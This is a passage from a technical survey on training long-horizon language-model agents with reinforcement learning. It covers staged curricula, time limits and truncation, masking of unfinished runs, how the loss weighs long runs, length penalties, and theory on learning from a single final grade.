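Motwani and colleagues support the staged approach with a proof. They consider a task of $H$ steps in which step $j$ succeeds with probability $q_j$ if all earlier steps were correct. The agent then passes a version that stops after $h$ steps with probability

$$s_h = \prod_{j=1}^{h} q_j .$$

The trainer estimates the gradient from $N$ graded runs. The useful part of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $s_h$, and the random variation in a single run shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{s_h}$. Motwani and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio using squared quantities, which gives

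$$\mathrm{SNR} = \Theta(N s_h),$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". (Without the squares, this is the same $q^{H/2}$ decline that Fu and colleagues derived.) To get half of the improvement that a noise-free update would give, the trainer needs a ratio of at least 1.

Training directly at full length therefore requires a number of runs per update that grows exponentially with $H$. If each of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time, about one run in 38,000 passes. Even an unlimited batch, which would remove the noise, would produce very little progress per update at the start, because the improvement itself is exponentially small then.

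A curriculum trains at length $k$ only when the earlier steps are already reliable. The chance of reaching step $k$ then stays above some constant $c$, the success rate that the developer wants on the full task. To end up there, every step must reach a reliability of $1-\varepsilon$, where

$$(1-\varepsilon)^H \ge c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln c}{H} .$$

The difficulty at each stage is now that failures become rare as a step nears its target success rate. The trainer then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ runs per update, which grows only linearly with $H$. For a 50% success rate over 100 steps, each step must succeed 99.3% of the time, so it fails only about once in 145 runs.

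The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Each step's length-specific skill has its own parameters, so training on shorter tasks can neither improve nor damage it. In a real network all lengths share parameters.
- The agent does not forget earlier steps while it learns later ones.
- Training moves to the next length only after the current step has reached $1-\varepsilon$.
- A shorter version of the task exists at every length, and solving it is the beginning of solving the longer one.
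- The remaining room for improvement at a step doesn't vanish too quickly as the step nears its target.

The h1 experiment did not meet the condition for moving to the next stage. After the second stage, the model solved 85.9% of single problems and 56.2% of pairs, so the second step succeeded about 65% of the time. Solving half of the five-problem chains would have required a success rate of about 87% at every step, and the final model solved under 10% of them. The gains in the table are therefore evidence for training in stages, but not a test of the theorem.

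The requirement for shorter versions is the hardest to meet outside synthetic tasks. A chain of maths problems can stop after any problem, but the DeepChem repair has no natural one-command version with its own test.

### When stages are unnecessary

*R-Horizon* (2025) used a similar chaining method but trained at each length directly. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 11.8% of eight-problem chains before this training. Training on single problems lowered that to 8.4%, training on pairs raised it to 21.4%, and training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. All of the trained models solved between 94% and 97% of the same problems one at a time, so testing on single problems would have shown almost none of the difference.

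Direct training probably worked here because passes were common. The researchers kept only chains with an expected success rate above 25%, calculated by multiplying the model's success rates on the individual problems. That formula tends to overestimate success on chains, but the starting rate was probably still much higher than the 3.6% in h1. Whether a developer needs stages seems to depend on how often the agent passes at the target length, and the number of steps matters mainly because it affects that pass rate. A random mix of one to four problems also worked well in *R-Horizon* (47.8% on the eight-problem chains), which is another reason to doubt that h1's failed mix reflects a general problem with mixing lengths.

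The longest chains weren't best for everything. On single AIME 2024 problems, models trained on pairs scored 65.4%, compared with 62.9% for those trained on chains of four and 57.9% for those trained on single problems.

### Extending the limit in stages

Real projects are hard to cut to a chosen length, but a developer can always limit how long the agent works on them. The limit also caps what the agent can learn. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) treats an open question in algebra as a search for a sequence of moves. The agent could not solve any problem that needed more moves than the limit, but setting the limit too high slowed training considerably. Varying the limit during training helped the agent solve problems that a simpler search method could not.

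Language-model agents show similar effects. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that agents trained with a short limit often stopped too early in tests, even when they had much more time. A fixed limit of 20 steps produced longer attempts but slowed learning because credit assignment was noisier, so the researchers raised the limit during training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, so a limit that suits one set of tasks may not suit another. Developers can also wait until test time to raise the limit, as Pu and colleagues did for CANOPY.

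Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, extended the limit for much longer work. Their 106-billion-parameter agent reproduces machine-learning papers by writing the code and running the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. They began with supervised training on overlapping pieces of a stronger model's runs. This raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such reproductions, from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average number of turns from 115 to 733. They then used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, later extended to four and six:

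| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| After supervised training | 55.9 |
| Two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Liu and colleagues did not train an agent with a six-hour limit from the start, or give an agent the same amount of extra training with a two-hour limit, so the gain could come from the gradual extension, the longer limit or more training. Most of the total improvement came from the supervised stage.

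*KLong* also used a judge model to score the code against a detailed rubric, so a half-finished reproduction earned part of the reward. After supervised training, the agent worked for 8.9 hours on average in tests, so a two-hour limit would have stopped most of its attempts. With a pass/fail grade for the complete reproduction, nearly all of the stopped attempts would have scored zero. A developer who uses such a grade needs a first time limit long enough for at least some runs to finish.

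### Agents that stop too early or carry on too long

Training length can affect when an agent stops working as well as how often it succeeds. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied this with supervised training. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 59,000 recorded command-line runs, keeping only the first part of each run, up to a cut-off. The trained models then made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work:

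| Cut-off (tokens) | Training time (hours) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10 | 78 | 24 |
| 8K | 22 | 97 | 25 |
| 12K | 35 | 111 | 29 |
| 16K | 51 | 110 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues describe the 4K model as under-persistent and the 16K model as over-persistent. Both problems appeared on a task to write a simple web scraper. The 4K model identified that its output was wrong but treated the error as acceptable, and it succeeded in two of eight attempts. The 8K model succeeded in all eight. The 16K model succeeded in five, and in its failed attempts it often broke a working script while trying to fix a small formatting issue. On a task in the text editor Vim, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13.0 turns, and the 16K model succeeded in three, averaging 23.1.

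The extra persistence was useful elsewhere. In one task, the agent has to modernize a Fortran program and can repair the build only after it fails. The 8K model succeeded in three of eight attempts and the 16K model in seven.

Success counts for single tasks are noisy, and Dang and colleagues treat differences of one or two successes as chance. On the Vim task, the 4K model, which supposedly gives up early, averaged 28.3 turns, and the 12K model did worst, with one success. Successful runs got longer overall, from 10.8 turns at 12K to 12.7 at 16K, but some of that increase may come from solving tasks that need more turns. The descriptions of failed attempts are better evidence for over-persistence than the averages.

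Supervised training also has no grade to discourage an agent from breaking a working solution. Under pass/fail grading, a run that breaks its solution fails, which discourages the habit if other runs in the group pass. The results of Dang and colleagues therefore don't show that reinforcement learning on long tasks would produce the same behaviour.

They do agree with h1 on starting short. A model trained first with the 8K cut-off and then on the longer runs up to 16K made 123 successful attempts instead of 110. Keeping only the three-quarters of the longer runs whose later parts the 8K model found most predictable raised this to 126. Most of the gain came from the two-stage schedule, though the second stage also gave the model extra passes over the long examples. Keeping half of the longer runs still gave 122 successful attempts and cut total training time by 23% compared with training at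 16K from the start.

### A procedure for setting and revising the length

The evidence doesn't support one best training length, but it does suggest a way to look for one. The thresholds here are starting points.

1. **Describe the target tasks.** Record how many steps successful attempts take and what the agent has in its context near the end. Set the turn or time limit high enough for the longest solution that training should reward.

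2. **Run a pilot at several lengths, including the full one.** With 32 runs per task, a pass rate of about 5% gives 80% signal coverage. If most full-length tasks reach that, train on them directly.

3. **Otherwise, start with the longest tasks that reach the threshold.** Let some of the short tasks begin partway through a long one, with its files and command outputs already present. Nie and colleagues did not test this remedy, but their results suggest that practising only the openings of long tasks can leave an agent unprepared for what comes later.

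4. **Test at the next length and at full length during training.** Add longer tasks when the agent passes them often enough to learn from them. Keep some shorter ones, which give a steady signal and will reveal forgetting.

5. **If only the short tasks improve, find out why before lengthening.** Put the agent into correct states from late in a long task and check its next few actions. If it chooses badly there, include such states in training or change what the agent sees. If it chooses well but still fails complete attempts, small errors are accumulating or it isn't recovering from them, and practice on longer tasks is more likely to help.

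6. **Read failed runs after each change of length.** Count the runs that stopped despite a visible fault. For a sample of the others, rerun the tests on saved intermediate versions to see whether the agent had a passing solution and then broke it. Early stopping is a reason to lengthen the tasks or the limit. If the agent increasingly breaks working solutions, add short tasks back or return to the previous stage.

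7. **Compare each extension with more training at the current length, using equal compute.** Keep the longer setting only if it gives a better score on full-length tasks that the agent has not trained on.

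## Handling runs that are cut off, finish late or count for less in the update

Even with accurate tests and tasks of a suitable length, training can put long runs at a disadvantage. A limit may stop the agent before it submits its work. The trainer may discard a run because it finished late, or the update formula may give a long run's tokens less weight than a short run's.

### What a time limit means for the value estimate

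*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for training environments, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends it, usually success or failure. It is truncated when a time limit stops it even though it could have continued. In the DeepChem repair, `submit` terminates the episode and the turn limit truncates it.

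The difference between termination and truncation matters when a critic estimates the reward still to come. No reward can follow termination, so the correct estimate is zero. If the run was truncated, the agent could still have received reward, so the trainer should use the critic's estimate for the last state. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the race ends after a fixed number of laps, the driver can cross the line too fast to make the next corner, but if only a training limit stops the run there, the driver should learn to take that corner safely.

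Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what happens when a trainer confuses the two. In one of their tests, an agent moves around a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or after three steps. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every cell. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the trainer moves the estimate toward a target:

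$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ended, for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that can't see the clock gets contradictory lessons about the same cell. On its first two steps the target includes the value of the next cell, and on its third step it doesn't. The estimate settles on an average of the two:

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1).$$

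With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. One move further away, the value averages 31.3 with the time limit, compared with about 47.5 without it. Two moves further away, it averages 19.7, compared with 46.0. The agent learned to head for the nearest goal from every cell, even when it had no time to reach it.

The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Given this, the gridworld agent went to the nearest goal when it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. If the limit is only there for convenience in training, the trainer should use $r + \gamma v(s')$ at the cut instead of $r$. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping, where bootstrapping means using one estimate to update another. With this change, the agent learned to head for the 50-point goal, even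 though no training episode lasted more than three steps.

The two remedies taught a simulated one-legged robot different behaviour. When its input included the time remaining, the robot threw itself forward just before the time limit to gain distance, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only a few hundred.

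A developer of a repair agent has to make the same choice. If users will also stop the agent after 50 turns, the limit is part of the task, so the agent should see how many turns it has left, and an unfinished repair should count as a failure. If the developer set the limit only to save computing time, scoring an unfinished run as a failure teaches the agent something false about the task.

Bootstrapping also needs a critic with reliable estimates. The random starts in the gridworld often put the agent close to a goal, so the critic could learn the value of nearby cells. If every repair attempt starts from the original bug report and the limit is too short for any solution, no attempt passes, and the critic's estimate at the cut will stay near zero.

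### Unfinished runs in training without a critic

GRPO has no critic, so it has no $v(s')$ to add when a limit stops a run. It uses the reward the run earned, which under a pass/fail grade is usually zero. A run one command short of a correct repair then gets the same score as one that had made no progress.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that early in reinforcement learning of a software-repair agent, about 20% of runs used up their turns or tokens without submitting anything, and all of them scored zero. When tested, the code left by 24.3% of these runs solved the issue, so about one run in 20 overall was a correct repair scored as a failure. The agent often kept writing and revising its own tests instead of submitting, partly because those tests were stricter than the task required. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed.

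They responded by automatically submitting the current code when a run hit a limit, with a correct repair then earning 0.5 instead of 1. They also told the agent after every turn how many steps it had left. In the training run with these changes, the average reward rose from 0.35 and the agent gradually used more turns, so the half reward did not simply teach it to rush.

The half reward can still count against a correct repair, because *SWE-Master* compares each run's reward with the average of the others in its group. In a group of eight, if one of the other seven runs passed on time and the rest failed, a late but correct repair has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.14 = +0.36. If six of the seven passed on time, its advantage is 0.5 − 0.86 = −0.36, and the update makes its actions less likely. This is reasonable when the task itself has a turn limit, but when the limit is only there to save compute,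 it penalizes a sound approach for being slower.

Automatic submission also requires a task that the tests can grade when it is unfinished. This is usually true of a half-edited code library, but it may not be true of a database migration that stops midway, because the migration might have needed only one more command to work.

### Masking, penalties and longer limits

Many trainers exclude unfinished runs from the update, a practice called masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which multiplies a run's contribution by 1 if the model reached its own end marker and by 0 if the limit stopped it. Masking avoids penalizing good work done before the cutoff, but it also removes the penalty for runs stuck in a loop, a problem Golubev and colleagues pointed out.

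Masking works badly when many runs hit the limit. If 60% do, a group of eight keeps about three. Even if half of the finished runs pass, the chance that a group has both passes and failures falls from 99% with eight runs to 75% with three. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a project where a large share of runs were legitimately long. Masking removed most of the batch, and the few runs left in each group usually had the same grade. The reward stopped improving, and the loss curve didn't show why. The developers fixed the problem by raising the limit.

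A trainer can also mask more selectively. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested this on coding models. It left an unfinished run unmasked if its answer was incorrect or its last 128 tokens repeated the previous 128, and masked only a fraction of the rest. With complete masking, scores rose quickly and then dropped. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher scores than either complete masking or none. Output length also grew faster with more masking, which suggests that penalizing unfinished runs limits length.

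Anyone who masks a run must also decide whether its reward still counts in the group average. In a group with five passes and three unfinished runs, if the trainer removes the unfinished runs completely, the passes' rewards all equal the average and produce no update. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, keeps the rewards of unfinished runs in the average but gives their tokens no gradient. The five passes then have positive advantages, and the model learns from them. The drawback is that the unfinished runs' negative advantages are not applied, so the update no longer balances within the group.

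Without masking, the limit itself acts as a penalty on length. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens in its experiments on reasoning models. About a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of training, but that share soon became small. The paper describes this as an implicit selection pressure against very long responses. The pressure is useful if the model was wordy, but harmful if the hardest problems need long responses. An explicit penalty, such as *SWE-Master*'s half reward, at least lets the developer choose how strong the pressure is.

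Raising the limit deals with the cause, but it uses more compute, especially early in training when many long runs are useless. Raising it in stages, as *KLong* did with its time limit, can reduce this compute. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites DeepScaleR, a maths model whose developers raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. They reported using about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at the full length throughout.

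If the tests can grade unfinished work, grading it seems better than masking it, because grading distinguishes runs that made correct repairs from runs stuck in loops. Otherwise, the developer should first raise the limit until the longest solutions worth learning fit. Masking the few runs that still don't finish is then safe, as long as most of them aren't stuck in loops.

### Runs that finish late

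Long runs take up a large share of training time. *Libra* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured a 14-billion-parameter model on R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks, and found that the longest 10% of runs accounted for more than half of the time spent generating runs. In another of the paper's tests, going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens made generation take 95 times as long, but the update only about four times as long.

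An asynchronous trainer updates the policy as soon as enough runs have arrived, while other machines keep generating new ones, so hardware doesn't sit idle until the slowest run ends. But short runs arrive first. If 100 workers start together, half on five-minute tasks and half on fifty-minute tasks, an update that uses the first 50 runs will include only five-minute tasks.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this bias and several measures against it. The Korean company built the 250-billion-parameter model for long agent tasks. Before the first update, the training system generates several batches' worth of runs so that long ones have time to finish. It then sorts the waiting runs by length, divides them into bins and draws one run from each bin, so every batch contains both short and long runs. Within a bin, it takes the oldest run first, before that run becomes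 too old to use. The report does not measure how much these steps helped.

The bias at startup should fade if the trainer eventually uses every run. Once the system has been running for a while, long runs reach the trainer at the same rate as workers start them, only later. The bias lasts only if a rule discards long runs. Such rules are useful in asynchronous systems because the policy may have changed several times since a long run began. The run then partly reflects the choices of an outdated model, and training on too much old data can make the policy unstable.

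The simplest rule discards any run that contains a token generated more than a set number of updates ago. Upstage wanted to avoid wasting the compute used on long runs, so its system checks what share of a run's tokens are recent enough. If the share is high enough, the system trains on the run with the old tokens masked. Otherwise, it drops the whole run.

Suppose a run lasts ten updates, and the trainer accepts tokens up to four updates old. When the run ends, about 40% of its tokens are recent enough to use. If the minimum share is 30%, the trainer keeps the run but masks the first 60%, so that part has no effect on the policy. The masked part may include the agent's plan and its search for the right file. Masking is still better than losing the whole run, but the agent then learns how to begin a task mainly from tasks that it finishes quickly.

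Other systems start more runs than they need and stop when enough have finished. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in the training system ROLL Flash to avoid waiting for slow or broken environments. In one configuration the system starts 153 runs to get 128, so up to 25 of them, about one in six, may never count. The extra runs cut training time on software tasks by 7–8%. But the rule drops slow runs whether a server is stuck or the agent is still working through a hard task, so hard tasks will lose more runs.

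*DARTS* (2026) deliberately introduces a preference for short answers. It generates extra answers to each problem and fills the training group mostly with short ones, plus some long ones. The model learns to be concise even though the reward formula has no length term.

Discarding long runs removes the rare long successes, which are the only examples of how to finish the longest tasks. Most long runs do fail. Chen and colleagues found that failed runs on R2E-Gym were concentrated at extreme lengths, and two of their examples made 46 and 50 tool calls before hitting the ceiling of about 41,000 tokens. But a run that hits a ceiling usually fails because of the ceiling, so the pattern partly reflects the limit itself. Chen and colleagues use better scheduling to speed up training without discarding any runs. Their system moves a run to hardware better suited to long inputs when a failed command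 or a large output suggests the run will be long.

### Infrastructure faults scored as failures

A crashed container or a full disk can also end a run, and a carelessly designed trainer scores the result as the agent's failure. Long runs are more likely to be affected. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a fault, a 20-turn run hits one about 2% of the time and a 200-turn run about 18% of the time. Scoring these faults as failures would discourage long runs even if the agent did everything right.

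*SWE-Master* and Solar Open 2 both record why a run failed and exclude failures caused by the environment, which leaves some GRPO groups short of runs. For Solar Open 2, Upstage fills a group with copies of its valid runs if more than half are valid, and otherwise drops the group. A group of eight with five valid runs gets three copies. The copies add no new information, and if the trainer copies the only passing run, one success counts as two. Excluding runs also doesn't correct for losing more long runs than short ones. It is still fairer than scoring them as failures, but repairing the server, as Pu and colleagues did for CANOPY, is better than either.

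A time limit in minutes can cut off a good run on a slow or overloaded machine, even though the same run would have finished in time elsewhere. A limit on turns or tokens is fairer, unless users will care how many minutes the task takes.

### How the loss weighs long runs

A run that is kept after collection can still count for less if the loss averages within each run before averaging across runs, as the original GRPO formula does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this averaging creates a length bias.

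Take two passing runs of 500 and 20,000 tokens, each with an advantage of +1. The table compares averaging within runs with two alternatives, one that averages over all the tokens in the batch and one that divides every run by the same constant, here 20,000:

| Averaging rule | Weight per token, 500-token run | Weight per token, 20,000-token run | Long run's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
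| Within each run first | 0.001 | 0.000025 | 50% |
| Over all tokens together | 0.000049 | 0.000049 | 97.6% |
| Constant divisor | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 97.6% |

Under the first rule, a good action in the longer run gets one-fortieth of the reinforcement it would get in the shorter run, so among passing runs the rule favours shorter ones.

If both runs fail, each has an advantage of −1, and the numbers are the same but negative. A bad action in a run where the agent wanders for 20,000 tokens then gets a fortieth of the penalty it would get in a run where the agent gives up after 500, so among failing runs the rule favours longer ones. Averaging within runs therefore weakens the training signal from each action in a long run, whether the run passes or fails, and is not simply a penalty on long tasks. Its overall effect on length depends on how passing and failing runs differ in length.

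Liu and colleagues proposed the constant divisor as part of Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, responses at first grew longer with both methods. With standard GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers in tests much shorter. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant divisor. Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in the code of five open-source projects that used PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect developers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text has the same fixed length.

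Switching to Dr. GRPO's unbiased formula doesn't remove every difference between learning from passes and learning from fails. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models trained only on correct answers with models trained only on incorrect ones, and the differences in performance remained after the switch.

Averaging over all tokens also gives equal weight to every token in a batch, but it has its own side effect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, trained agents with one run per task and used the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Suppose such a batch contains a 500-token pass and a 20,000-token fail. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel if each run has equal weight. With pooled averaging, the pass contributes +0.01 and the fail −0.49. In general the weights add up to

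$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, T)}{\bar T},$$

where $R$ is the reward, $T$ the length of a run and $\bar T$ the average length. When failures tend to be longer than successes, the sum is negative and blame dominates the update.

The effect on training was severe. Hu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve maths problems with Python and continued its training with each rule for about 150 updates:

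| | Response length (tokens) | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 2,573 | 3.87 | 18.8% |
| Averaging within runs | 2,518 | 4.01 | 17.2% |
| Averaging over all tokens | 3,947 | 2.18 | 45.3% |

Runs became much longer under the rule that penalized long failures more heavily, although one might expect them to become shorter. The experiment has only one training run per rule, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

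The result seems to contradict CANOPY, which did worse when it averaged within runs first. The baseline may explain the difference, because CANOPY compared each run with others on the same task. Hu and colleagues show that the imbalance largely cancels in that case if the runs have similar lengths. Similar lengths are less certain for agents than for maths problems, because one failed command can start a long chain of repairs in one run and not in another. The constant divisor doesn't avoid the imbalance either, since it gives the runs in a batch the same relative weights as pooled averaging.

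For group-relative training on long tasks, equal weight per token is still the better starting point, because otherwise the agent learns very little per action from its long successes. With a batch-wide baseline, the evidence favours averaging within runs. In both cases, the covariance of reward and length is easy to calculate and shows whether long failures are dominating the update.

### Discounting and length penalties

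Discounting affects long runs more directly, because it changes what the agent is trained to maximize. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, the return at the first token is 0.95 for a successful 500-token run and 0.14 for a successful 20,000-token run. A 500-token approach that works 20% of the time therefore has an expected return of 0.19 at the first token, higher than the 0.14 for a 20,000-token approach that always works. Collecting more runs would only strengthen the agent's preference for the less reliable approach. For a task with a fixed end and a single final grade, the developer can set the discount factor to 1, as Lu and colleagues do in their sample configuration.

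An explicit length penalty, like the one that Golubev and colleagues used, can be gentler. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* subtracts

$$\lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{L - L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

from the reward of a run with $L$ tokens. Here $L_{\max}$ is the limit, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the length at which the charge begins and $\lambda$ is the largest possible charge. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, a safe length of 16,000 and $\lambda = 0.5$, a passing run of 20,000 tokens earns 0.75 instead of 1.

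GRPO can greatly amplify this modest penalty. Suppose all eight runs in a group pass, and only that one exceeds the safe length. Without the penalty, the group would produce no update. With it, the mean reward is 0.969 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so the long pass gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.02 cuts the penalty to 0.01, but the advantage is still −2.65 because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the penalty. As the agent improves and more groups contain only passes, the length penalty becomes the only training signal from those groups.

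Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be −0.22 for the larger penalty and about −0.01 for the smaller one, so the developer's choice of $\lambda$ would matter again. A developer who wants to keep the division can apply the penalty only to groups that also contain a failed run, or drop the penalty for tasks that need long solutions.

### Log entries that reveal each fault

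Average reward is a poor warning sign for these problems. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, pooled averaging lowered it only from 0.430 to 0.403 while the share of runs at the limit more than doubled. More specific records help:

| Log entry | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Reason each run ended, by task | A limit that is too short for some tasks |
| Test result for the work left at the cut | Correct repairs that score zero |
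| Runs and mixed groups left after masking | Masking that removes the learning signal |
| Runs started, finished and used, by task | Collection rules that drop slow tasks |
| Share of old tokens masked, by position in the run | Early decisions that get no update |
| Environment faults per turn and per task | Crashes scored as the agent's failures |
| Average length of passes and of fails, separately | A length bias from averaging within runs |
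| Covariance of reward and length in each batch | Long failures that dominate the update |
| Passing runs with a negative advantage | A late-submission or length penalty that outweighs success |

Developers who record run length also need to compare it with success on the same tasks. A falling share of unfinished runs, like the one in *PAEC*, could mean that the agent has learned to work efficiently or that it has stopped attempting long solutions. To find out which, developers can track the pass rate on tasks whose shortest known solution is long. If that rate falls while the average reward rises, the agent is giving up on those tasks.

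## Choosing between one final grade and rewards along the way

Even if the limits and the loss are fair, the agent still gets only one number per run. A developer can give it more information by rewarding intermediate steps, but these rewards take work to build and can teach it the wrong behavior. Whether they are worth the effort depends on how much information a final grade leaves out, which theorists have studied in simplified settings.

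### Whether length alone makes learning harder

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy must grow with the episode's length $H$. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they capped the total reward of an episode at 1, which is true of every pass/fail grade. They conjectured that the number grows in proportion to $H$.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the conjecture false for tabular problems, which are small enough to list every state and action in a table. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows only polynomially in $\log H$. The algorithm starts from a finite list of policies guaranteed to contain a nearly optimal one. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of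 its length. To evaluate the policies, the algorithm records the outcome each time the agent takes an action in a state, then strings these records together to simulate runs of policies it has never tried.

That algorithm takes exponential computing time. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found a practical one that needs about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

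episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall from the best possible average reward. The first term is what a one-step problem with the same states and actions would cost. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithmic dependence on length, but their number of episodes is exponential in the number of states.

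These results may seem to contradict the formula $q^H$, under which passes become exponentially rare as tasks get longer. The difference is in how the learner uses failed runs. GRPO learns nothing from eight failures in a group of eight. A tabular algorithm keeps every transition it has observed and steers later episodes toward actions it has rarely tried. In a maze, a failed walk still shows where some of the doors lead, so the learner can complete its map long before a random walk would find the exit. (The exponential saving that Motwani and colleagues proved for a curriculum concerns learners that use only the grades, so it doesn't conflict with these results either.)

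The results leave out much of what makes long agent tasks expensive:

- They count episodes, not steps. A 1,000-step episode counts the same as a 10-step one, though it may take a hundred times as much computing. Li and colleagues count an episode as full even if the agent stops early.
- They hold the number of states fixed while the episodes get longer. A language-model agent's state includes everything it has seen so far. If ten different things could happen at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after 20 steps.
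- They assume that an action has the same effects at every time step. If the effects can change with time, a factor that grows with length comes back, as Zhang and colleagues note.
- They concern algorithms that explore systematically, whereas developers of language-model agents mostly use GRPO and similar methods, which learn from whatever the current policy happens to try.

So length isn't a fundamental barrier to learning from a final grade, but GRPO may still fail to learn a 300-step task.

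### How much information a single grade loses

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared final and step-by-step rewards directly. They consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded runs that show only the total reward of each run. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then trains on it as if someone had supplied the step rewards. For any policy, the resulting error in its estimated value is at most on the order of

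$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor. Learning from totals is therefore no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in length.

Errors in the learned reward function, such as too much reward for the third step and too little for the seventh, can't easily cancel out unnoticed when many runs pass through the same state and then go different ways. The total error before that state would have to cancel the total error after it for every combination of paths, so both totals must be nearly constant.

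The number $C$ measures coverage, meaning how well the recorded runs include the situations and actions that a better policy would use:

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)} .$$

The numerator is the probability that the better policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and the denominator is the same probability for the policy that produced the data. If the better policy makes a certain edit in half its runs and the data policy makes it in 1%, the ratio is 50. If the edit never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

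Coverage can be very poor on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices and the data comes from an agent that chose at random. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the right action appears in half of the runs and $C = 2$. If the state includes the whole history, coverage at the last step depends on how often a run gets all 20 choices right. That happens in about one run in a million, so $C$ is about a million. Jia and colleagues point out that the second case applies to language models when their state is all the text so far. A model that recognizes similar situations in different histories may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

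Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when each run has only a single label. With rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, a learner that sees only each run's total reward needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs, while the known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ appears even in a chain with one state per step and two actions, where there is nothing to explore.

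They also studied a grade closer to pass/fail, in which a run earns 1 only if every step succeeds. The number of runs needed can then grow as $2^H$, even when $C$ is at most 2. The problem is like a lock with 20 switches that opens only when all are set correctly. A random setting almost never opens it, and a failure gives almost no information about any one switch. By their bound, getting within 1/8 of the best possible result takes at least about 262,000 runs. Feedback on each switch would reveal the combination after a few attempts.

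This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which applies when the total is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. The lock can meet that condition if the state also records whether all the switches so far are right, but then $C$ rises to about a million.

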